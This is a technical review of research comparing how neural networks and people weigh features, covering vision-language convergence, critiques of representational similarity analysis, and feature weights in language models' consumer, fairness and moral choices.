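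Colour illustrates the difference between encoding a feature and weighing it. Huh and colleagues found that representations learned from text alone arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, but in a separate study colour had little effect on ChatGPT-3.5's choices between objects. This comparison isn't a direct test of the difference, because the studies used different models and the descriptions given to ChatGPT-3.5 often left colour out. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reported a related pattern in ratings of about 4,442 words. Language models' ratings were close to people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but less close on sensory features and especially on movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

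A model's answers can also match human similarity judgments more closely than its vectors do. Du and colleagues found that similarities inferred from the answers of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, correlated with people's at 0.70, while cosine similarities between its vectors correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

These models had no human odd-one-out judgments to learn from, but they learned from enormous amounts of text in which people describe, compare and classify things. It would therefore be a stretch to say that they became human-like "without human data".

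### Why vision and language may stay apart

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that vision and language models won't fully converge at any scale, because pictures and text contain different information. A caption that calls a picture "green" doesn't specify the shade, and no amount of computing can recover it from the word.

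They ask when a linear map can turn one model's vector for every concept into the other model's vector for the same concept. Let v_i be the vector for concept i in one model and w_i its vector in the other. Their theorem states that such a map exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers a_i,

Σ a_i v_i = 0 implies Σ a_i w_i = 0

Every exact linear relation in the first model must also hold in the second. If zebra = horse + stripes among the vision vectors, the same must be true of the language vectors, because a linear map turns a sum into the sum of the mapped parts.

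Two models can share an ordinary analogy even if no linear map converts the first model's representations into the second's. Suppose one model places four concepts at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another places them at (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). In both, the step from the first concept to the second equals the step from the third to the fourth. But a linear map that sends 1 to (1, 1) has to send 4 to (4, 4), not (4, 2). The second coordinate holds information that the first model lacks.

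Gideoni and colleagues also prove that if two models have exactly the same similarity matrix, some linear map between them preserves distances. They used captioned photographs to test how far real models are from having identical matrices. In one case, two photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96 and their captions 0.44. In another, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the photographs −0.06. Across the dataset, the typical gap between a vision model's similarities and a language model's was 3.3 times the gap between two language models. The gap between two vision models was 1.3 times the gap between two language models.

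The factor of three is weaker evidence than it seems. The two vision models were different sizes of DINOv3, and the two language models were also close relatives, so we would expect small gaps within each pair. When the researchers compared DINOv3 with the vision half of CLIP, the gap was 10.9 times the baseline, far larger than the gap between vision and language. The measure can't separate the effect of modality from that of training, and because it compares raw cosine values, it also picks up differences in how widely each model's similarities are spread.

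The analogy test is more convincing. Gideoni and colleagues collected images for 746 concepts from a standard set of word analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". For this example, they calculated queen − king + man and checked whether "woman" was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time and every vision model less than 45%. But the analogies came from language research, and many involve countries and cities, which are hard to show in a picture. A set built from visual relations might favour vision models. Larger vision models did slightly better than smaller ones, which Gideoni and colleagues take as support for partial convergence.

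Exact maps aren't a practical test on their own, because a map with enough adjustable numbers can memorize the concepts it was fitted to. The researchers therefore tested whether a map generalizes. A typical vision-language model joins a vision network to a language model through an adapter, which translates image vectors into a form the language model can use. The researchers trained such systems without paired examples of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, that the vision network and the language model had each already learned. The table shows how often the systems then detected those concepts.

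| System | Concepts left out | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The adapter mostly couldn't place pizza correctly from its relations to other foods, though it should have been able to if the two halves had shared one similarity structure. The larger system did better.

Gideoni and colleagues then trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision networks. Versions whose vision and language halves had more neighbours in common tended to do better on tests of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests that depend more on reasoning, the correlation was close to zero, so the result doesn't simply reflect better vision networks. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that fixing the mismatch reduces the errors.

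These comparisons are all between models, so none measures agreement with people. They are evidence against the strong claim that every good model reaches the same representation. If vision and language models end up with different similarities, at most one can match people's exactly, and people's own similarity judgements can differ depending on whether they see colours or read their names. The comparisons don't rule out the weaker claim that models converge on the information they share, which is close to what Huh and colleagues suggested.

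### How much depends on the training objective

Chang Ortega and colleagues found that networks trained on a mixture of two objectives match people best. This gives a reason to look beyond size, because the networks compared on each test were equally large and had the same training data. A number α sets the mixture, from 0 for learning only to label images to 1 for learning only which images are likely. The best α was about 0.3 for relying on the parts of an image that people find informative, about 0.8 for reproducing human uncertainty over labels, and mostly between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other tests.

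The cue conflict result is less clear than the others. Reliance on shape rose steadily with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixtures. The researchers consider the score at α = 1 unreliable because that network never learned to categorize. The most human-like mixture also differs from test to test.

*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* made a similarly controlled comparison. Networks with the same architecture, images and random starting points matched human similarity judgments better when trained to reproduce a language model's representations than when trained on category labels. Neither study rules out convergence at much larger scales, where the training objective might matter less, but both show that changing the objective can make a network more human-like without making it bigger.

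### What scale has been shown to change

The best-supported effect of scale is that more capable language models share more neighbours with vision models. There is much weaker evidence that scale brings a model's feature weights closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that size made no clear difference to how often vision networks matched human choices. On the coarse triplets in Levels, the largest of three classifiers did worst. Du and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,171 triplets and still found notable differences from people.

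Most of these models are small or old by current standards, and the hypothesis is about where training eventually leads, so it could still be right. A good test would compare models that differ only in size, including some much larger than those studied so far, and measure how much each human dimension contributes to each model's similarities, without fitting anything to human judgments. Until someone runs this test, the success of larger models on other tasks is not a reason to assume that they weigh features as people do.

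## The view that alignment scores do not show how a model weighs features

The evidence for both misweighting and convergence consists largely of scores for how well two sets of similarities agree. Some researchers doubt that such scores can show which features a model weighs heavily. Fitting a model to human data can hide how it weighed features beforehand. If two features always occur together in the test images, a score can't show which one the model responds to. A feature with little effect on a model's similarities can still determine its output.

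These objections don't imply that models weigh features as people do. Some come from critics of neural networks as models of human vision, such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, and others from people who use the scores themselves. Andrew Lampinen co-wrote some of the main work arguing that vision models misweigh features, and he also led the research on features that models use but represent weakly.

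### A flexible fit can reproduce any similarities

In a fitted comparison, the similarity matrix is

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ = XWWᵀXᵀ

As before, X holds the network's vectors, one row per image, and W is the p × p matrix fitted to people's choices, where p is the number of units. Suppose the network has at least as many units as images, and no image's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Then X has full row rank, and for any similarity matrix on those images, some W will produce it.

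We can write any target similarities that are dot products as AAᵀ, where each row of A holds one image's coordinates in some space. If A has fewer than p columns, we can add columns of zeros. We then need a W that satisfies XW = A. Because X has full row rank, XXᵀ has an inverse, and W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹A is a solution. With this W, S equals AAᵀ, whatever the network has learned.

For example, suppose a network with three units represents a strawberry as (1, 0, 0), a toy car as (0, 1, 0) and a banana as (0, 0, 1). These representations are all equally different from one another and encode neither colour nor food. If the rows of W are (1.41, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1.41, 0, 0), the similarity becomes 2 for the strawberry and banana, 1 for the strawberry and car, and 0 for the banana and car. The network now seems to weigh both food and colour, with food weighted a little more, but both weights came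 from W.

Testing on new images exposes this trick. If a cherry activated a fourth unit of its own, nothing in the fit would place it near the strawberry. Such testing is necessary in practice because, in Avitan and Golan's simulations, each fit used about 990 images and 17 of the 20 networks had more units than that.

### Whether new images are enough

Nobody knows the true human representation, so nobody can check directly whether the model that best predicts people is the right one. Avitan and Golan therefore replaced the people with a model they knew, and tested whether the usual analysis could identify it:

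1. They fitted a full W for each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments.
2. They adjusted each fitted model's temperature so that its answers varied about as much as people's do.
3. They picked one model as the source and used its predicted probabilities to draw one answer for each of up to 4.2 million new triplets.
4. They fitted all 20 models to these synthetic answers from scratch, including the source, and tested them on images left out of the fitting.
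5. They counted a success if the source predicted the remaining answers best.

They did this 30 times with each model as the source, at each dataset size. Random guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. The analysis identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than 50% with 100,000, and still less than 80% with 4.2 million. Its mistakes were systematic, and it often picked a ResNet-50 version of CLIP when another model had produced the answers.

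Reducing every model to 500 dimensions didn't prevent the failures, so they aren't explained by networks with more units having more parameters to fit. Adding ten more models, mostly trained on images with captions, lowered the success rate to about 70%. Even identifying the source's type of training (with labels, without labels or with captions) succeeded less than three-quarters of the time. This somewhat weakens the earlier finding that networks trained on captions match people better, because that pattern was clearest after fitting.

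Avitan and Golan traced the mistakes to two properties of the models. One is how much fitting changes a model's similarities, which they measured as 1 minus the correlation between its dissimilarity matrices before and after. The other is effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of dimensions that carry much of the variance:

ED = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal axis. Four equal variances give an ED of 4, but if one axis has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each, the ED is 1.06. The table shows both properties for five of the models, along with their accuracy on the human judgments.

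| | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy after full fit | Change in similarities | ED after fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 59.3% | 0.21 | 50 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.17 | 16 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.9% | 53.5% | 0.45 | 48 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 0.55 | 218 |
| SimCLR | 38.8% | 56.9% | 0.48 | 38 |

Sources whose similarities had changed a lot were harder to recover, probably because such a model has to make the same large change again from limited data, whereas one that started closer to people has less to learn. Sources with a higher ED after fitting were also harder to recover, but this result is less certain. With another measure of dimensionality, the effect of dimensionality was no longer significant, but the effect of the change in similarities still was.

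### Zero-shot scores as a reply

One response is to fit the models less flexibly. Avitan and Golan found that this made the analysis more reliable at identifying the source, but the models then predicted people less well. Average accuracy on the human data was 43% zero-shot and 55% with a full fit. Fitting also reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 17 percentage points to 9 and changed their order. SimCLR rose from 17th to 5th place, and ConvNeXt-L fell from 6th to 16th.

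This is a dilemma for someone who wants the best predictor of human choices, but much less of one for someone who wants to know how a network weighs features, because that question is about the network before anyone adjusts it. For the second purpose, a poor zero-shot score is a finding, not a defect of the method. Avitan and Golan defend some flexibility because even a model that processed images much as people do would probably not match them perfectly without any fitting.

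Zero-shot scores depend on the layer, the similarity measure and the details of training. ViT-L/16 scored 53.7% here, but another large vision transformer scored 34.8% on THINGS in the 2024 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues. A single zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence about an architecture in general.

The same difficulty arises in brain research. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* compared nine varied networks with recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex, and all nine predicted the recordings well after training and fitting. Defenders of RSA can point to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which used simulations to validate tests that handle flexible models and generalize to new people and images. Those tests can show that one model predicts better than another, and that the difference is not due to chance in the sample, but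 not that the better model uses the same features as the brain.

### Features that go together in the test images

Scores can also mislead without fitting. Suppose a researcher tests two systems on a plush dog, a plush cat, a tin car and a tin bus. One system compares toys only by texture and the other only by category. Each gives two toys a distance of 0 if they match on its feature and 1 if they don't. The researcher then repeats the test with a plush dog, a tin cat, a plush car and a tin bus.

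| Pair | Texture system, first set | Category system, first set | Texture system, second set | Category system, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and bus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and bus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and bus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the two systems is 1 on the first set and −0.5 on the second, although neither system has changed. The first set also can't show how a system that used both features would weigh them. Every animal in that set differs from every vehicle in both texture and category, so the squared distance between any animal and any vehicle is w_texture + w_category. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore give the same distances as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and collecting more judgments on the same toys would not distinguish between them.

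Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that this can happen with real networks. They trained VGG-16 to sort photographs into ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. These copies relied entirely on the pixel, so they sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on the originals.

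For some of the copies, the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the ordinary network. When the test photographs contained the pixel, these copies matched the ordinary network about as well as a second ordinary network would. Copies with other arrangements scored much lower. In a similar experiment, a network that relied on a small white patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did.

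The researchers had to search for positions that would produce these matches, so the results show only that a misleading score is possible. In a further experiment, more relevant to ordinary datasets, they placed the pixels by hand according to familiar categories, with the pixels for living things near one another and those for faces near one another. They used no brain data to choose these positions. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score. Colour or texture could have the same effect as the pixel if it followed the same categories.

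Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such coincidences explain any published result. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* that the datasets in use probably contain them. This is probably true to some extent. For example, the earlier THINGS dimensions mixed *plant-related* with *green*.

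Decision variable correlation, which Qian and colleagues used on the same macaque recordings, is less vulnerable than some other measures because it compares two systems separately within each category. A patch that is identical in every picture of a car can't explain why two systems agree on *which* cars look most like planes. But a feature that varies within a category, such as the background, could still make the result misleading.

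### Prediction and controlled experiments

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) criticize the way researchers test models. Most studies measure how well a network predicts people's responses to a varied set of images, without changing one feature at a time to find out which features produce the match. They borrow a comparison from two other researchers, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though the two work in completely different ways.

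They give the example of Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks on how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. It draws partly on experiments that altered images in 17 ways. One of these experiments compares photographs with line drawings to test how much shape matters. Brain-Score averages the results, so the overall score does not show the effect of any one alteration.

In a reply, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that neural networks let psychologists study the broad landscape of human representations without overlooking individual findings. This is a good reason to keep using networks and large image sets, but it doesn't address the problem of coinciding features, because the same features can coincide throughout a broad set of images. Reporting results for each condition separately would answer part of the criticism of Brain-Score with little extra work.

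*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) describes an experiment in which people and networks learned categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged, such as which part was above the other. The networks seemed to do as well as people on the original objects. When the researchers kept the parts but swapped their positions, people changed their answers, but the networks didn't because they relied on the parts alone.

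### Features that are used but weakly represented

Even a perfect set of test images would not show what a model does with its representation. Suppose a network represents each object with two numbers. The first is 3 if the object is red and −3 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if it is food and −1 if it isn't. If half the objects are red and half are food, redness accounts for 90% of the variance. But the next layer can multiply the second number by 3, so that both features count equally. Any later layer can reweight features this way, much as a researcher does with W.

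The small network in Lampinen and colleagues' *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* had a similar imbalance. Its easy feature took up about ten times as much variance as its hard one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The remaining entries were irrelevant.

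The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterward, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training some networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two features but didn't close it.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, each of which leaves a different pattern in the representation. When the researchers counted every pattern involving the four relevant entries and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the networks computed both perfectly.

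The bias sometimes favours a harder feature. The researchers trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. Simple convolutional networks learned colour first and represented it most strongly. ResNets also learned colour first, but they represented shape most strongly. When the pictures contained three objects and the questions had two possible answers, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. A network's architecture and the form of its task can therefore change how strongly it represents a feature without greatly affecting how well it can report that feature.

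These differences can make RSA misleading. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

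A low RSA score also doesn't prove that two networks do different things. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) showed that when the inputs have certain symmetries, representations that serve a task equally well can have different similarity matrices. During training, a network can drift from one of these representations to another, which changes its similarity matrix.

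### Changing a feature inside the model

To check that their network used both features, Lampinen's group changed its representations directly. They calculated the average difference between representations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. Doing this for the easy feature could reverse every answer about it without altering any about the hard one. The same was true for the hard feature, except that very large changes also affected answers about the easy one.

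A *smaller* change was enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature. The two-number example shows why, since turning "red" into "not red" means moving from 3 to −3, a distance of 6, while turning "food" into "not food" means moving only 2. A feature that contributes little to the similarities can be just as important to the output and easier to disrupt.

Causal experiments also have limits. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose which features to change using the same tools that favour strongly represented features, so they may never test the weak ones. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others and make that feature seem like the only cause. The best safeguard is to describe the model's behaviour as fully as possible and look for any part that the known features don't explain.

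Strongly represented features matter when another system learns from the representation. Lampinen's group trained new classifiers on their networks' vectors, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one. This is an important limit on the objection, because a feature's share of the variance can help predict how a new classifier trained on a network's vectors will behave, even if it is a poor guide to what the network itself does now. Training new classifiers this way is a common use of large vision networks.

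### What this means for the earlier findings

There is still a case for misweighting, but a narrower one. Without any fitting to human data, ViT-L did barely better than guessing on the coarse triplets in Levels. Coinciding features can't explain that result, because they make two systems look more alike. The result shows that the classifier's similarities differ from people's, but not that the classifier fails to use the missing distinctions when it labels an image.

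The improvement after fitting, which carried over to other datasets, is still good evidence that the networks encode much of what people use. Avitan and Golan's simulations show that it is much weaker evidence about which network was closest to people before fitting.

The finding that networks favour visual over semantic features rests on better evidence than a single score, because Mahner and colleagues compared dimensions separately and also altered images to find out what each dimension responded to. However, they measured only the network's response to those alterations. In a stronger test, people would also judge the altered images, so that the human and network weights came from the same controlled change.

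The evidence for convergence is more vulnerable to this objection because it consists of agreement between models. Two models could give an image the same neighbours while relying on different features, if those features tend to occur together. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may look alike mainly because the easiest features dominate all of their representations. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, in which efficient learning pushes different systems towards the same solution. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the comparisons on images where easy features such as colour and background don't correlate with category. If the neighbours still matched, the optimistic explanation would be much more convincing.

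## How language models weigh features when they choose and judge

Language models can answer questions in words, so researchers can ask them to make decisions as well as judge similarity. For example, they can ask a model which of two products to buy or which of two people a car should spare. Weights estimated from these decisions show what affects the model's output, while similarities between its vectors often don't. The weights also depend heavily on the question asked.

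### Estimating weights from choices

To estimate weights, researchers describe two options by their features, vary the features independently of one another to separate their effects, and record which option the model picks. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a standard formula for such choices, the logistic model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_k d_k

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_k is how much higher A scores than B on feature k, and β_k is that feature's weight. The constant β₀ measures any general preference for the option labelled A.

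Suppose a premium jar of jam is two quality points better than a standard jar and costs $3 more. A person and two models have these weights:

| | Quality weight | Price weight | Log-odds of premium | Chance of premium | Value of one quality point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | $2 |
| Model A | 4 | −2 | 2 | 88% | $2 |
| Model B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 27% | $1 |

Model A makes the same trade-off as the person and differs only in choosing more consistently, although model B looks more similar in the raw coefficients because it has the same quality weight as the person. Logistic coefficients reflect both the trade-off and the consistency of the choices, so noisier choices shrink all of them, just as raising the temperature does in the odd-one-out task. They also depend on units, so measuring the price in cents would divide its coefficient by 100. Researchers therefore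 have to put the weights on a common scale before comparing people with models. The simplest is the ratio of two weights, in which the noise cancels out.

The same method works for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can give too much weight to length or flattery.

### Price, quality and context

People weigh features differently in different situations. According to one theory of consumer choice, someone buying jam in a farm shop sees it as a treat and cares more about quality, while the same person in a convenience store sees it as a staple and cares more about price. This resembles Nosofsky's idea that attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested whether language models make the same shift.

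They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write descriptions of 100 products, including chef's knives, dish soap and watercolour paints. Each product came in five versions of rising price and quality, and GPT 5.4 rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. Twelve models then chose between neighbouring versions. Before most questions, the models read one of ten cues, which came in five pairs:

| Type of cue | Pleasure | Practicality |
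|---|---|---|
| Purchase trigger | Curiosity or a possible upgrade | Routine replacement |
| Shop | Specialty page with staff picks | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a small reward | An ordinary purchase |
| Reasoning | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase |

To measure the weights, Sun and colleagues raised the premium version's price in steps, up to double, and separately made small changes to its described quality. With these variations, the dataset has about 140,000 questions. For ten of the models, they could read the log-odds of each answer directly. (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't reveal them.) Leaving out the control terms, they fitted

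log-odds of premium = β_H H + β_R log r + β_HR H log r

where H is 1 after a pleasure cue and 0 after a practical one, and r is either the multiple applied to the premium price or the ratio of the two quality scores. β_H measures how far the cue moves choices towards the premium version in general. β_HR measures how far it changes the *weight* of price or quality. If models behaved as the theory says people do, β_HR would be positive for both, because pleasure cues would make price count less and quality count more.

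All ten models responded sensibly to price and quality. On average, doubling the price ratio lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44. All twelve models picked the premium version more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often.

But the weights didn't shift as predicted. Across the 50 combinations of model and cue type, only 26% showed both expected changes, 12% showed the reverse of both, and 62% showed one without the other. If the direction of each shift were random, 25% would be expected to show both. The shop cues produced both changes most often, in six of the ten models, and the purchase triggers produced both in none. No model showed both changes for every type of cue.

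A cue can therefore make the premium jam more attractive without making the models give more weight to quality or less weight to each dollar of price. Anyone who looked only at the choices would conclude that the models responded to context as humans do.

Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the cues. Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 4B, while the two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, all four showed the human pattern for the reasoning cue, which is close to an instruction about what to focus on. For the other cues, reasoning had inconsistent effects.

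The study's main weakness is that no people answered these questions. The human pattern comes from the theory and from earlier experiments with similar cues, so people's weights might also shift less neatly on these products than the theory predicts. The result is strong evidence that the models don't follow the theory, and somewhat weaker evidence that they differ from people.

The weight a model gives a feature can also change with the wording of the question. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of numbers, baby names or invented cities, using 50 paraphrases of the same question. All five models in their main comparison favoured the higher number, 70% to 79% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Some paraphrases strengthened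 particular preferences and others weakened them, usually for no reason the researchers could find, so weights estimated with one wording may not hold for another.

### Fairness, cost and reported emotion

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested people and models on the same task. In each of 60 rounds, one player split 30 points with another, in proportions from 15:15 to 20:10. An observer with 10 points could spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the first player's points to zero. Before deciding, the observer reported how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. The observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four language models. The researchers ran each model once for each adult, giving it that person's age, gender and personality scores.

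To estimate the weights, Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict who would punish. Unlike the logistic model, it can capture features that matter only in combination, but it has no single coefficient for each feature. They therefore used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, to divide each prediction among the features:

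φ_k = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S))

Here S runs over every set of features that doesn't include k, |S| is the number of features in that set, v(S) is the prediction when only those features are known, and n is the number of features overall. In other words, we reveal the features one at a time, note how much the prediction changes when feature k appears, and average that change over all possible orders.

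Suppose the predicted chance of punishment is 40% when we know nothing, 70% when we know only that the split is unfair, 70% when we know only that the observer feels bad, and 80% when we know both. Whichever feature we learn first adds 30 points and the other adds 10, so each feature adds an average of 20 points over the two orders.

For people, fairness had the largest share of the total (34%), followed by cost (31%), the pleasantness of the reported emotion (21%) and its intensity (14%). The last two columns of the table show the direction of each effect, and a positive number means the feature made punishment more likely.

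| | Largest contributor | Effect of emotion | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Fairness, 34% | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | Fairness, 54% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fairness, 37% | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| o3-mini | Pleasantness of emotion, 43% | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pleasantness of emotion, 41% | 0.56 | −0.18 |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave the most weight to emotion, but they responded to cost more like people than the other two models did. The models also treated fairness more like a rule than people did. Their punishment rates jumped as soon as the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, while people punished more as the split became more unequal.

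The finding about cost is better supported than the one about emotion. The researchers set the cost independently of the split, and the models' punishment rates clearly changed less with cost than people's did. Emotion, however, depends partly on the split. Suppose a language model decided purely by how unfair the split was and reported bad feelings as a by-product. XGBoost could still use those feelings as a stand-in for unfairness when predicting the model's choices. SHAP explains XGBoost's predictions rather than how the language model decided, so it would then attribute part of the predictions to emotion, as in the example above.

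The percentage shares also ignore the direction of a feature's effect. The features ranked in the same order for GPT-3.5 as for people, but GPT-3.5 punished *more* when punishment cost more.

When Liu and colleagues ran the task without asking about feelings, both people and models punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. This shows that asking about emotion affects the decision, but the reported emotion itself may not, since the question might simply draw attention to the unfairness. All four models are now old, so current models may weigh these features differently.

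### Weights in moral dilemmas

The largest set of human moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. It collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026). Each feature's weight is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much the feature changes the probability that people spare someone, averaged over all the other features. An AMCE of 0.49 for youth means people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger person.

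Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations. This produced nine weights for each, for features such as age, social status, species and whether the person was crossing legally. Takemoto then calculated the straight-line distance D between each model's nine weights and the human ones. It shrank slowly with the number of parameters S:

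D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold reduces its distance from people by about 21%, and halving that distance would take about 1,000 times as many parameters. Models that reasoned before answering were closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

Part of this trend may reflect how consistently models answer rather than what they prioritize. AMCEs are differences in probability, so noise pulls them towards zero, and a model that answered at random would have a weight of zero on all nine features. If small models answer more erratically, they will be further from people even if they have the same priorities. The overall distance also doesn't show which weights differ from people's.

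*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about scale, finding that more capable models were further from the average American. It measured how much weight models give to broad moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty, and compared the results with a representative sample of US adults. Most models gave more weight than Americans to the concerns that liberals emphasize and less to those that conservatives emphasize. The sample of questions and answers was small. Both results could still be right, since this study compared models with Americans on a wider range of problems, while the other compared them with an international crowd on car accidents.

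*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) suggests that agreement on moral judgments can conceal different views of why people act. Its two human samples, one first-hand and one second-hand, differed by 0.34 scale points in how much they attributed an act to duty. For every model, the corresponding difference was close to zero. The study also gives an example of an uninformative similarity score. When the researchers removed all differences between experimental conditions from the human ratings, the result still scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the original ratings.

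It is also hard to say how much one extreme act should count. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people judged which of two people was morally better. In five of the comparisons, one person had done something very good and something bad, while the other had done two moderately good things. On these, the participants agreed with the combined preference of ten models about half the time, no better than chance. The results suggest that models and people may combine good and bad acts differently, but five comparisons are too few to say how the weights differ.

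Moral weights also depend on what researchers ask. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) had models decide whether to report someone, and varied the seriousness of the offence and the closeness of the relationship. When models predicted what *people* would do, their reasons relied much more on loyalty and less on fairness as the relationship became closer. When they were asked what was right, or what they would do themselves, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. The models seem to have learned that people favour their friends, but they apply this much less to their own decisions.

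People do make such shifts, at least in other dilemmas. In the human survey for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), participants chose to break a rule with a probability of 0.57. Adding details about a relationship raised this by 0.12, more than adding emotional details or details about consequences did.

### What makes a language model's concepts human-like

Similarity judgments cover a much wider range of features than any of these dilemmas. The triplet comparison by Studdiford and colleagues also shows which kinds of language models judge most like people. The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and calculated how much of the variance in the human map it explained. The fit can't stretch one dimension more than another, so a model scores lower if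 it gives a feature too much weight.

The models ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. The table shows how several of their properties relate to the score, first separately and then in a regression that controls for the others.

| Property | On its own | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Higher scores | 0.13 |
| Width of the main vectors | r = 0.54 | 0.048 |
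| Width of the feed-forward layers | r = 0.40 | 0.049 |
| Maximum length of input | r = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | r = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images | No effect | −0.102 |
| Number of parameters | r = 0.45 | Not significant |
| Amount of training text | r = 0.33 | Not significant |

Larger models scored higher, but size did not help predict scores once the analysis included the other properties. Instruction tuning, in which a model trains on examples of requests and good responses, was the strongest predictor, both in the original study and when the researchers repeated it with 213 words for emotions. The abstract lists attention head size as another leading predictor, but its effect was not significant in the regression.

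These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, and only a few were trained on images. Instruction tuning might also raise the score without changing a model's concepts, because the models had to reply with the name of an object, and a model that often fails to follow this instruction will produce a noisier map. A controlled experiment would train otherwise identical models with and without images, and with and without instruction tuning.

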